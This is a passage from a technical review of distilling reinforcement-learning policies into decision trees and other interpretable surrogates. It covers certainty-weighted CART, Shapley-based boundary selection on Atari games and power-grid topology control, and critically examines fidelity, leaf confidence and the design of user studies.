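Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, developed the same combination for linear policies instead of trees. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, also learns from a fixed set of the teacher's episodes. It raises the copy's expected advantage while penalising the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities. They derive this objective from a lower bound on the copy's performance, but the bound is very loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies the squared difference by 495,000. If the action probabilities differ by a total of 0.1 in even one state, the bound allows a loss of up to 4,950, on a scale where returns cannot exceed 100. In practice, they set the strength of the penalty by hand.

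Their experiments suggest when the advantage term is useful. On a pole-balancing task with 100 possible forces, many of them equivalent, adding the term gave higher average returns and more consistent results than cloning alone. On a version of MountainCar, where small errors do little harm, cloning alone was sufficient. They also copied a trading program into a linear policy that buys when the volume of open buy orders exceeds that of open sell orders, and otherwise sells. This rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

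Garrido-Merchán used the same reasoning to check finished copies. The return a copy loses depends on how much each disagreement with the teacher reduces the return and how often the teacher visits the state where it occurs. In a puzzle with 16,944 reachable states, Garrido-Merchán calculated both exactly and used them to bound each copy's loss. This bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter than one based on the disagreement rate alone. The calculation requires a complete model of the environment, which was available for the puzzle but not for Atari Pong.

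## CartPole, MountainCar and LunarLander: trees weighted by the teacher's certainty

VIPER gives a state more weight when a wrong action there would lose more reward. In the TU Wien diploma thesis *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Stieger (2025) instead weighted states by the teacher's certainty, which ordinary CART ignores.

There was some reason to think this discarded information would help. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) copied Atari-playing networks into other networks, training some copies on the teacher's top action alone and others on its graded preferences over all actions. The graded preferences gave better copies on all four games they tried. In Breakout, the copy reached 94.7% of the teacher's score with graded preferences and 77.6% with the top action alone. Stieger kept the single label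 for each state and used the teacher's certainty as a weight.

### Putting certainty into the Gini formula

Stieger used two kinds of teacher. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability for every action, and certainty is the highest of these:

certainty(s) = max π(a | s)

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs Q-values. Stieger converts them to numbers that add up to 1 with the softmax function, then takes the highest:

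certainty(s) = max [ exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b) ]

The maximum is over the actions a, and the sum runs over all actions b. The tree-growing algorithm is still CART, but its impurity formula adds up certainties where it used to count examples:

certainty-weighted Gini = 1 − Σ (Cₖ / C)²

Here Cₖ is the total certainty of the examples in the group with action k, and C is the total for the whole group. The uncertainty-weighted version replaces each certainty with 1 − certainty.

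Suppose six cart-pole states reach a node. The teacher pushes left in three of them, each with certainty 0.9, and right in the other three, each with certainty 0.55. Plain Gini impurity is 0.50. The certainties add up to 2.70 for "left" and 1.65 for "right", or shares of 0.62 and 0.38, so the certainty-weighted impurity is 1 − 0.62² − 0.38² = 0.47. If the states are weighted by uncertainty (one minus certainty) instead, the totals are 0.30 and 1.35. "Right" then dominates with a share of 0.82 to 0.18, and the impurity is 0.30.

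The weights matter when CART has to choose which states to get wrong. Take a node with five "left" and five "right" states. All have certainty 0.75 except two of the "right" states, one at 0.95 and one at 0.55. Two splits are available, and each puts four of the "right" states in a pure branch and leaves the fifth among the "left" states. These are the impurities after each split, averaged over the two branches in proportion to their number of states:

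| State left on the wrong side | Plain Gini | Certainty-weighted | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confident one (0.95) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| The hesitant one (0.55) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

When a tree must misclassify either a state where the teacher is certain or one where it is uncertain, plain CART weights both errors equally. Certainty weighting makes the tree more likely to misclassify the uncertain state, which protects the teacher's clearest decisions. Uncertainty weighting does the opposite, because it concentrates on the region where the teacher switches from one action to the other. Stieger argues for uncertainty weighting because the tree has to place its thresholds in that region.

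A DQN teacher is uncertain, however, when the actions have nearly equal value, so a mistake in those states should lose little reward. Uncertainty weighting therefore emphasizes roughly the opposite states to VIPER, while certainty weighting emphasizes similar states to VIPER, but less strongly.

Weighting by certainty is mild when there are two actions. The top probability is then at least 0.5, so no state can weigh more than twice as much as another. In the CartPole example that Stieger plotted, certainties ranged from roughly 0.55 to 0.80, a ratio of about 1.5. As one would expect from such similar weights, the certainty-weighted trees were close to the unweighted ones. Weights based on uncertainty can differ by any factor, because uncertainty can fall to zero.

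The weights also don't distort the tree's own confidence if they affect only the splits. In Stieger's algorithm, a leaf outputs its most common label, counted without weights, so the share of the leaf's examples with that label still estimates fidelity, though unreliably when the leaf is small. Passing the same weights to a standard library as sample weights distorts the leaf's confidence, as VIPER's resampling does.

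### The same policy with a different certainty

A PPO teacher's certainty is a probability in the sense that the agent samples its actions from the policy's distribution during training. Q-values, by contrast, are expected returns, in whatever units the designer chose for the reward.

Suppose a DQN teacher assigns values of 1.0 and 1.1 to two pushes. The softmax gives the better push a certainty of 0.525. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values to 100 and 110 and raises the certainty above 0.999, even though the policy and the physics of the cart and pole stay the same.

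With two actions, the certainty depends only on the gap between their values:

certainty = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Rescaling the rewards multiplies all the gaps by the same factor but changes the weights very unevenly. For example, two states with gaps of 0.01 and 0.1 have uncertainties of 0.498 and 0.475, so an uncertainty-weighted tree weights them almost equally. After the rewards are multiplied by 100, the gaps are 1 and 10, and the first state weighs about 5,900 times as much as the second. Certainty weights change less. They become nearly uniform if the rewards are very small (all close to 0.5) or very large (all close to 1), and uniform weights are equivalent to plain CART. VIPER avoids this problem because all its weights grow by the same factor of 100, so the probability of drawing each state stays the same.

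The difficulty was known long before the thesis. Rusu and colleagues pointed out that Q-values have no upper bound and their scale depends on the rewards in the game. They divided them by a temperature of 0.01 before applying the softmax, which has the same effect as multiplying the rewards by 100. Green, Vineyard and Koç (2019), in *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization*, argued that Q-values behave unpredictably when treated as a distribution, and found no need for a temperature when copying PPO's action probabilities. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) still includes one for Q-values. Stieger's formula has none, which amounts to a temperature of 1 for every task.

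Dividing each gap by the teacher's average gap would cancel the units, but the result would still measure relative preference, not the probability of being right. The choice of units also matters outside tree-growing. If an operator let a DQN controller act only at certainties above 0.95, the controller might act in almost no states under one choice of reward units and in almost all of them under another.

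### The experiment

Stieger tested the weightings on CartPole, MountainCar and LunarLander. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. The state has eight variables, and the controller can fire the main engine, fire either of two side engines, or do nothing.

Stieger trained 50 teachers for each combination of task and algorithm, differing only in their random seed, for up to two million steps. Teachers qualified for copying only if they solved ten evaluation episodes in a row at some point. All 100 CartPole teachers qualified, as did 22 for MountainCar and 66 for LunarLander. This is a large sample for the field, but some of the qualifying teachers were not very good. The qualifying PPO teachers for LunarLander solved an average of 74% of 100 further episodes.

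The trees had a maximum depth of 2, 3 or 5 and learned from 10, 50 or 100 episodes played by the teacher. The training data therefore contained no states reached by the tree, so the drift problem that DAgger addresses remained. Stieger compared plain CART with both weightings and with a third method, which weights each example by how strongly the variable under consideration influenced the teacher's output.

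Stieger paired each weighted tree with the plain tree from the same teacher and settings. The differences within pairs were neither normally distributed nor symmetric, so Stieger used a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two results within randomly chosen pairs. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions in which the average difference is at least as large as the real one. Stieger treated p-values below 5% as significant.

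The table shows the percentage of episodes solved across all three tasks, with p-values for the difference from plain CART:

| Maximum depth | Plain CART | Certainty | Uncertainty | Influence of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 (p = 30.5%) | 1.9 (p = 0.1%) | 2.4 (p = 0.2%) |
| 3 | 40.7 | 40.8 (p = 74.8%) | 38.0 (p < 0.1%) | 36.5 (p < 0.1%) |
| 5 | 46.0 | 46.1 (p = 90.0%) | 44.8 (p = 7.2%) | 44.5 (p = 10.5%) |

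Certainty weighting made no detectable difference to episodes solved, fidelity or average score at any depth. Uncertainty weighting lost 2.7 percentage points at depth 3, three times what it gained at depth 2. It also lowered average fidelity from 80.2% to 80.1%, a drop that was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

The uncertainty and influence weightings make very shallow trees solve the tasks more consistently, as Stieger concludes, but these trees still fail about 98 times out of 100. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, and none of the methods solved CartPole at that depth when copying a PPO teacher. The successes must have come from the remaining cases, and a few lucky trees could account for many of them.

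The p-values also slightly overstate the evidence. The analysis by depth involved 27 tests (three methods, three measures, three depths), so one or two would fall below 5% by chance if the weightings had no effect. A strict correction requires p-values below about 0.19%. The result for uncertainty weighting meets that threshold, and the one for the influence of variables is right at the limit. Each teacher also supplied several trees at each depth, trained on different amounts of data, so the pairs were not fully independent. The improvement at depth 2 is probably real for these teachers, but it is too small to justify using the method.

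### Why the weights mattered so little

If every example in a group has the same action, the group's impurity is zero under any weights. A tree that can keep splitting will therefore reproduce its training labels regardless of the weights. Weights can change the result only when the tree is too small to separate all the examples with different actions.

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, proved related results for class weights, which make all examples of a rare class count more. As the classifier's complexity grows with the data, the weighted and unweighted versions come to rank cases identically, and their decisions differ only by a shift in the threshold. Weighting does change small trees. In one of their examples, the probability of the rare class rises steadily from 5% to 25% as a single variable goes from 0 to 1, and giving both classes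 equal total weight moves the first split from 0.50 to 0.43, according to their formula. The weighted and unweighted trees still lie on the same curve of precision against recall, the two standard measures of how well a classifier finds a rare class. Sakho and colleagues found that weighting helped only in more complicated cases, where the rare class was concentrated in an isolated peak. Stieger's weights vary from state to state, so the theorems do not apply directly, but the experiments also show small effects, limited to small trees.

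The weights may also have been too weak. Stieger tried raising them to powers from 0.1 to 10 on CartPole at depth 5. Squaring raises the ratio between certainties of 0.9 and 0.55 from 1.6 to 2.7, and the tenth power raises it to about 138. With PPO teachers, higher powers slightly lowered the scores of certainty-weighted trees. With DQN teachers, they raised the scores of both certainty- and uncertainty-weighted trees, though the results varied a lot. The main tests used only a power of 1, so a stronger weighting might still help with DQN teachers. But the power would be hard to choose sensibly while the certainties depend on the units of reward.

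The choice of teacher mattered much more than the weighting. CartPole trees copied from PPO teachers solved more than 80% of episodes at depth 3 and above, while those copied from DQN teachers did far worse. Fidelity predicted success poorly across tasks. MountainCar trees of depth 5 matched their teachers in over 95% of states, yet solved their task less often than CartPole trees that matched their PPO teachers in about 93% of states. In LunarLander, the trees agreed with their teachers about 70% of the time and almost never landed successfully.

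Tree size probably explains most of the failure in LunarLander. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and its trees performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks. In LunarLander they did much better than the teacher, which had performed poorly. Trees of that size are hard to read, though, so they don't provide a short explanation of the landing policy.

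More training data did not always help either. On CartPole with DQN teachers, trees of depth 3 to 5 improved and then got worse as the number of training episodes rose, with depths 3 and 4 scoring best at about 50 episodes. Stieger calls this overfitting, but overfitting normally shrinks with more data. More likely, the extra data bring the small tree closer to the one that best separates the teacher's actions in the states the teacher visits, and that tree is not the best at balancing a pole. If so, reweighting the same states by certainty would not address the main problem.

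### Dropping sensors from a ventilation controller

The second half of the thesis applies trees to a controller for heating, ventilation and air conditioning in a simulated office building with several zones. The teacher is a PPO network with 37 inputs, including temperatures, humidity, carbon dioxide levels, airflow and power use. It chooses a control strategy and sets target temperatures, target humidities and the proportion of fresh air. Stieger had recordings of the controller at work but no access to the simulation.

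For this case Stieger used plain CART without certainty weights. One tree of depth 6 predicted the control strategy and another the numerical settings. Stieger trained both on two years of recordings and tested them on the following year. The first tree chose the same strategy as the network 90% of the time. The second was off by an average of 0.78 °C for temperature and 3.9 percentage points for relative humidity, though the temperature error was 1.81 °C in one zone.

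Carbon dioxide levels dominated both trees, and they also ranked first when Stieger directly measured how strongly each input influenced the network. This is probably because carbon dioxide shows whether people are in the room, and an empty room needs little heating or fresh air.

Stieger then kept the nine most important inputs and replaced the other 28 with their long-run averages. With these inputs, the original network chose the same strategy as before 97% of the time. Its target temperatures changed by 0.75 °C on average and its humidity targets by 3.4 percentage points. *How Many Sensors are Necessary?* (Stieger, Stippel and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim, based on this result, that the building could do without more than 70% of its sensors. Some of the 37 inputs are calendar and clock signals, which need no sensor, so the share of sensors saved may be somewhat different.

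The test shows that the network made little use of most inputs in the recorded situations. It does not show whether the building would stay comfortable and efficient under the trees or the reduced network, because neither ever controlled it. All the recorded states came from the full controller, and a reduced one could reach states that were never recorded. A rarely used input can also matter a great deal on a few unusual days, which would barely affect an average over a year.

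Stieger also could not train a new controller on the nine inputs alone. The thesis's CartPole results show why that matters. The measure of influence ranked the pole's angle as the least important variable, but when Stieger retrained teachers without it, the PPO teachers almost always solved the task and the DQN teachers failed to learn it. Rankings from plain trees were better for CartPole and worse for LunarLander. Adding the two rankings worked best, with retrained teachers solving 67.8% of episodes across both tasks, compared with 58.2% for influence alone and 45.4% for trees alone. It is reassuring that the ventilation study also used both methods, but dropping inputs based on a sensible-looking ranking can still remove something a controller needs.

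## Atari games: surrogates fitted where the policy changes its action

Stieger's uncertainty weighting gave states where the teacher was uncertain more influence over the tree. Other work went further and fitted surrogates only to states that appear to lie on the boundary between two actions. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduced this method, now known as SILVER, on cart-pole and MountainCar. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) later trained on every state the teacher visited instead of selecting boundary states.

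### From pixels to Shapley values

The Atari teachers take as input four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A convolutional neural network compresses these into 16 features, which the surrogate uses as its input. VIPER's Pong tree used seven measurements of the ball and paddle, but these 16 features have no names. A reader can easily apply a rule such as "Feature 12 is at most 14,173" but cannot learn anything about the ghosts from it. The surrogate also makes only the last stage of the policy readable, because the features still come from a neural network.

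The next step attributes each decision to the features by means of Shapley values, which economists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(C) be the teacher's average output over the states that match the current one on a set C of features. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i added) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. This is the average change in the output from learning feature i, over all the orders in which one could learn the features.

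For example, a cart-pole teacher with only two inputs, angle and angular velocity, might push right with an average probability of 0.5. That probability averages 0.8 over states with the current angle and 0.7 over states with the current angular velocity, and it is 0.9 in the current state. Learning the angle adds 0.3 if the angle is learned first and 0.2 if it is learned second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Learning the angular velocity adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its Shapley value is 0.15. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the current output and the average output, which here is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

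With 16 features, there are 65,536 subsets to consider for every state. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Simsek, 2025) describes this amount of computation as an obstacle and offers a faster approximation.

### Finding states between two actions

The 2025 Atari method then works as follows:

1. Write each recorded state's Shapley values as a list, called its Shapley vector.
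2. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, using k-means, which groups points around central averages.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the recorded vector whose squared distances from the two centres are most nearly equal.
4. Look up the state that produced this vector and ask the teacher for its action there.
5. Fit a tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the states and actions from step 4.

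The original SILVER inferred the action from the clusters instead of querying the teacher policy. That can work with two actions, but with more than two, a state may lie near several clusters.

Each pair of clusters supplies one state. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which give 36 pairs, and Road Runner has 18, which give 153. Qian and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes per teacher, then trained the Ms. Pac-Man surrogates on 36 states.

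These are probably not the states where the teacher is least decided. In SILVER, Li and colleagues describe a boundary point as one where the policy is equally likely to take either action. But they prove that, for a deterministic policy, all Shapley vectors with the same action are equally far from the boundary surface, because the values in a state must sum to its action number minus the average. Distance from that surface therefore can't show how close the teacher is to switching actions. Distances from the cluster centres do vary, but they depend on which features account for the action, and these can differ between two states even when the teacher is equally sure of both. If the teacher outputs probabilities, an engineer could find the undecided states much more simply by looking for those with two nearly equal probabilities.

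The clusters may not correspond to actions either. The Ms. Pac-Man teacher trained with PPO took only four different actions in the 36 boundary states. If it rarely used the other five actions, several of the nine clusters shared an action, and some boundary states lay between two clusters in which the teacher took the same action.

### What boundary states do to confidence

If the selection does find the real boundaries, a leaf's proportions describe a narrow strip of states instead of the states met in play. Suppose a leaf covers 1,000 states from recorded games, and the teacher moves left in 980 of them and up in the other 20, which all lie along one edge. If the training set contains five states from that edge, three "left" and two "up", the leaf's confidence is 0.60, although the tree would match the teacher in 98% of the 1,000 states.

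A leaf's confidence can also be too high. It might receive three boundary states, all labelled "left", and have a confidence of 1.00, even though it also covers a large area where the teacher moves up. The training data has no examples from that area, so the mistake doesn't show up in training.

VIPER's resampling also distorts leaf proportions, but an engineer who knows the weights can largely correct this by dividing them out. Boundary selection omits most visited states, so reweighting the selected states can't recover the missing information. The remedy is to run new game states through the finished surrogate and count how often its action matches the teacher's.

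Support is also very low. Even if all 36 Ms. Pac-Man states fell into one leaf and had the same action, Laplace smoothing with nine actions would give that action an estimated probability of 37/45, or 0.82.

Logistic regression can fail more severely. It scores each action with a weighted sum of the features and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. In one worked example, Qian and colleagues apply it to a Ms. Pac-Man boundary state and get scores of 26.12 for the best action and 16.12 for the runner-up. Softmax converts these scores into a confidence of 0.99995, even though the method selected this state because it lies between actions. The likely cause is that 36 examples are easy to separate perfectly with this many features, and fitting then pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

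### Returns and agreement with the teacher

In SILVER, Li and colleagues used only linear regression. Their teachers were trained with DQN, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), a method related to PPO. All three cart-pole surrogates scored the maximum of 500 over 10 episodes. In MountainCar, the PPO and A2C surrogates outscored their teachers, and the DQN surrogate did slightly worse than its teacher.

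The published MountainCar rules don't fit those results. The PPO surrogate pushes left when

0.35 × position − velocity − 0.3 > 0

and otherwise pushes right. In the standard version of the task, position never exceeds 0.6 and speed never exceeds 0.07, so the left-hand side is at most −0.02. The rule always pushes right, which cannot get an underpowered car out of the valley. The A2C rule has the same problem. Either the experiment used rescaled variables or these are not the rules that produced the scores. The DQN's rule makes sense, since it amounts to pushing in roughly the direction the car is already moving.

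On the Atari games, trees fitted where the policy changes its action scored slightly higher than their teachers in three of six cases: PPO on Ms. Pac-Man, and DQN and A2C on Road Runner. Trees were generally the best surrogates and linear regression the worst. A surrogate's agreement with its teacher was a poor predictor of its score. A logistic regression copied from PPO played Ms. Pac-Man badly despite matching its teacher in 82.9% of states, while a tree copied from the DQN outscored its teacher on Road Runner despite matching it in only 54.7% of states.

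For ReShap, Qian and colleagues again recorded 1,000 episodes per teacher, but used all the visited states for training and kept Shapley values only for explanation. They also added LunarLander. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's:

| Game and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
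| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. In Ms. Pac-Man, action 6 is up-left, 7 is down-right and 8 is down-left. A linear model that averages 6 and 8 outputs 7, which moves the player right when both of those actions move left.

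The 198.4% is relative to the teacher's return and does not show how good the teacher was. LunarLander returns can be negative, and the task counts as solved at 200 points, so if a teacher averaged 50, a surrogate at 198% would still be only about halfway there. A surrogate can beat a weak teacher by failing to copy its mistakes. Here the tree agreed with the DQN in 78.0% of states, compared with 73.0% for logistic regression, but earned less than a quarter of logistic regression's return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary.

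Training on all states may work better than training on boundary states, but these results don't show this because the two Atari studies also differ in other ways. The number of features runs into the thousands in the 2025 study and is mostly below 30 in the 2026 study, and the A2C teachers behave differently. The only direct comparison used linear rules on cart-pole, and the two methods performed about equally well. A proper test would give both methods the same teacher, features and number of training states.

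### Confidence when every visited state counts

ReShap's leaf proportions describe states met in play, at least while the teacher is playing. One leaf of the Ms. Pac-Man tree copied from PPO holds 76,141 training states, and the teacher chose action 7 in 75,899 of them, or 99.7%. According to the paper's plain-language explanation of this decision, written by a language model, the agent regards the situation as a "high-certainty scenario". The leaf count cannot support that claim, because the network might have given action 7 only a slightly higher probability than another action each time.

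The 99.7% figure also comes from a tree that Qian and colleagues pruned to three levels for display. The returns in the table come from the unpruned tree. If nothing else limited that tree's growth, its confidence is close to 1.00 everywhere and is useless for deciding where to trust the tree.

The number of examples is probably misleading as well. The Atari version used here has no randomness of its own, and the standard setup varies only the number of idle frames at the start, up to 30. A teacher that always takes its top action may therefore have played the same few dozen games repeatedly. A leaf with 76,141 states could contain far fewer distinct situations, and a large tree could memorise the games. This might partly explain why the trees matched their teachers so closely on Atari but fell short on LunarLander, where every episode starts differently.

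The A2C teachers are an extreme case. On Ms. Pac-Man the teacher chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and on Road Runner it chose action 4 in all 278,159. Each tree is therefore a single leaf with perfect fidelity, a confidence of 1.00 and very large support. Qian and colleagues rightly set these results aside as uninformative, but an operator who saw only the confidence and support would rank these trees above all the others.

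### Did people trust the tree because it was faithful?

Both Atari papers include a study with human participants. The 2025 study had 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and the 2026 study had 50 people. Each used only Ms. Pac-Man and a single tree copied from PPO. Participants saw the tree and the feature values for four game states, and predicted which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and how long they took. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5. In another task, they watched paired clips of the network and the surrogate playing, and said how much they trusted each.

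In one question, Feature 2 was 6,187.5, Feature 4 was 765.0 and Feature 12 was 6,892.5. The 2025 tree first tests whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, then whether Feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, then whether Feature 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three conditions hold, so the answer is action 7, which anyone can find by comparing the numbers, without having seen the game.

That question comes from the 2026 study. Qian and colleagues present the questions as based on ReShap's own tree, but that tree first tests Feature 13, which the questions don't supply. The features in the questions and their scale match the 2025 tree, so the 50 participants probably rated that older tree, which was fitted to 36 boundary states.

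The 2026 paper charts the answers, times and trust ratings without stating averages, and the text of the 2025 paper reports no results for them. Both papers still conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

Even very high ratings could not show that trust tracked fidelity, because everyone rated the same tree and its fidelity never varied. Answers to the prediction questions were scored against the tree's output, not the network's. A tree that disagreed with the network in half of all states would have been just as easy to follow. The clips may also have influenced trust, because viewers may simply trust whichever player does better, and the researchers had chosen this tree partly because it outscored the network.

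Separating these influences would take at least four trees with similar game scores, one for each combination of short or long and faithful or unfaithful. Each participant would see one tree at random and examples of the network's actions in the same states, then predict the network's next action. If ratings varied with the tree's length but not with its visible disagreements with the network, readability would be the better explanation.

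## A 14-bus power grid: a tree and a forest copied from the same controller

A small tree is easier to read than a large forest, so an engineer needs a reason to choose the forest, such as better control. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled one neural controller into a tree and a forest, then ran all three on a simulated power grid. The tree and forest performed equally well and lasted longer than the neural controller, although the tree matched the neural controller's choices far more often than the forest did.

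### The grid and its half-trained teacher

If a power line stays above its thermal limit for too long, it disconnects. Its current shifts to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too, eventually blacking out the grid. Operators can relieve a line without cutting off customers by changing the connections inside a substation. Each substation in the simulation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and loads attach to. Moving a line from one busbar to the other redirects the current.

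Dmitruka and Freivalds used Grid2Op, a Python package that simulates such grids. Their grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. The state includes each line's loading (its current as a share of its limit), the busbar of every piece of equipment, power generation and demand, and several timers. The components add up to about 174 numbers. Every five minutes the controller picks one of 219 actions. An episode ends with a blackout or after 6,048 steps (three weeks).

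The teacher was a PPO network trained for 200,000 steps on stressed states, with calm periods skipped. Over training, its entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, fell from 5.35 to 1.40, which is still equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely actions. The network's value estimates explained only about 15% of the variation in returns.

The teacher was also a fairly weak controller, lasting a full week in 72 of 100 test episodes. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) describes an earlier agent that lasted a week in 965 of 1,000 scenarios on a 14-bus grid. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but the teacher could clearly have been better.

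### Results

To build the training set, Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities and stored each as a separate example. They limited the tree to 100 leaves. The forest had 100 trees with an average of 954 leaves each.

| | Do nothing | Teacher | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
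| Nodes | – | – | 199 | 190,628 |
| Agreement with teacher's top action | – | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Choice within teacher's top three | – | – | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Full three-week runs, out of 100 | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |
| Mean steps survived | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 | 4,728 |
| Mean reward | 1,821 | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |

A gap of 22 full runs is too large to be explained by chance differences between episodes. But the study tested only one teacher, one tree and one forest, so nobody knows how much the results would change if the teacher were retrained.

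The paper also claims that the surrogates need only a fraction of the teacher's compute for inference, but its timings don't show this. All three controllers took about 3 milliseconds per step, and taking no action took nearly 4, so the simulator must account for most of the time.

### Sampled labels and low confidence

Most of the surrogates in earlier cases learned from the teacher's top action. Sampling the labels changes what a leaf's confidence means.

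Suppose a leaf covers 1,000 states, and in each the teacher gives action A a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20%. Three draws per state produce about 1,500 labels for A, 900 for B and 600 for C, so the leaf chooses A with a confidence of 0.50. But this choice matches the teacher's top action in all 1,000 states. If the engineer had stored the top action instead of the draws, the confidence would have been 1.00. More data would not raise the 0.50, because it correctly estimates how often the teacher picks A when it samples.

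Low confidence here measures the teacher's uncertainty about which action to take. An operator who accepted only actions with a confidence of at least 0.9 would reject the surrogate's action in every state in this leaf, even though it always matches the teacher's top choice.

The same counts can also come from a bad copy. Suppose the teacher is completely certain in every state, but the leaf mixes 500 states where it wants A with 300 where it wants B and 200 where it wants C:

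| | Labels for A, B, C | Leaf confidence | Fidelity | States whose three labels all match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided teacher, same preferences throughout | 1,500, 900, 600 | 0.50 | 100% | 16% |
| Certain teacher, mixed leaf | 1,500, 900, 600 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |

The last column separates the two cases. An uncertain teacher gives the same label three times with probability 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ = 0.16, while a certain one always does. CART loses this information because it treats the three labels as unrelated examples. That also triples the apparent support, so a leaf with 98 labels may come from only 33 states. The simplest remedy is to use the teacher's top action as the label and store its probabilities alongside. The leaf then estimates fidelity, and the engineer can read the teacher's certainty from the stored probabilities.

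Sampling probably also explains why the forest agreed less with the teacher. It seems more likely that the small tree smoothed over contradictory labels than that the forest did, because smoothing reveals the dominant action. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest instead that the forest smoothed over these labels while the small tree captured the dominant actions. In the 50/30/20 example, a leaf deep enough to hold a single state with its three labels has a majority for A only 50% of the time. Another action has the majority 32% of the time, and the rest are three-way ties. If a leaf pools 100 such states, A is almost always the most common label.

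A tree with 100 leaves has to group many states in each leaf, whereas the forest's much deeper trees can fit the noise in the labels. Averaging the trees removes only part of this noise, since most of them train on the same noisy labels. The forest chose an action outside the teacher's top five in about 5% of test states, compared with 0.1% for the tree. This suggests that the forest was repeating actions rarely drawn from the teacher. Retraining the forest on the teacher's top actions, or limiting its depth, would test this explanation.

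### Why agreement did not predict performance

The 15-point gap in agreement made almost no difference to how well the tree and the forest controlled the grid. Over 100 episodes, the tree survived for 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804, and the tree reached each of the one-, two- and three-week marks as often as the forest did.

One reason is that Dmitruka and Freivalds measured agreement only on heavily loaded states from the teacher's runs, whereas the surrogates also met calmer ones when they ran the grid. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) compared neural copies trained on the teacher's states with copies trained on states they reached themselves. Training on the teacher's states was better only when agreement was also measured on the teacher's runs. Copies trained on their own states needed about a third as many steps to recover the teacher's performance. (Banks of if-then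 rules face the same mismatch between the states used to build them and those met in use.)

Many disagreements may also be harmless. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) calls an action "implicit do-nothing" if it sets a substation to the arrangement it already has. If two substations are already in the required arrangements, setting either one again leaves the grid unchanged, but choosing a different one than the teacher did still counts as an error.

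De Jong and colleagues found a similar gap between agreement and performance on another version of the 14-bus grid. They trained a neural network to copy two rule-based controllers that simulate every action before choosing. It matched 76.4% of their decisions in test states but got through 96.3% of days without a blackout, compared with 99.7% and 100% for the originals and 59.8% for doing nothing. Its mistakes were concentrated where similar grid states had different labels. In a sample of states, it was right 93% of the time when the most similar state had the same label and 44% otherwise.

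Agreement with the top action is also an odd standard when the teacher samples its actions. In the 50/30/20 example, the teacher itself would take its top action only half the time.

### How a copy can beat its teacher

Dmitruka and Freivalds attribute the improvement partly to this randomness. The teacher sometimes picked a poor action when several had similar probabilities, while the surrogates always took their top choice. The risk from rare mistakes accumulates over three weeks. If each sampled action has a 0.1% chance of being disastrous, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 stressed steps is 63%.

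In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a copy can gain in this way. Their simplest expert chooses the best action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random. With 219 actions and ρ = 0.4, it chooses the best action about 60.2% of the time and each other action about 0.2% of the time. A perfect copy that samples from these probabilities matches the expert, but if it always takes the most likely action, it is right every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on chess games by players rated up to 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 when it nearly always played its most likely move. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less varied training data.

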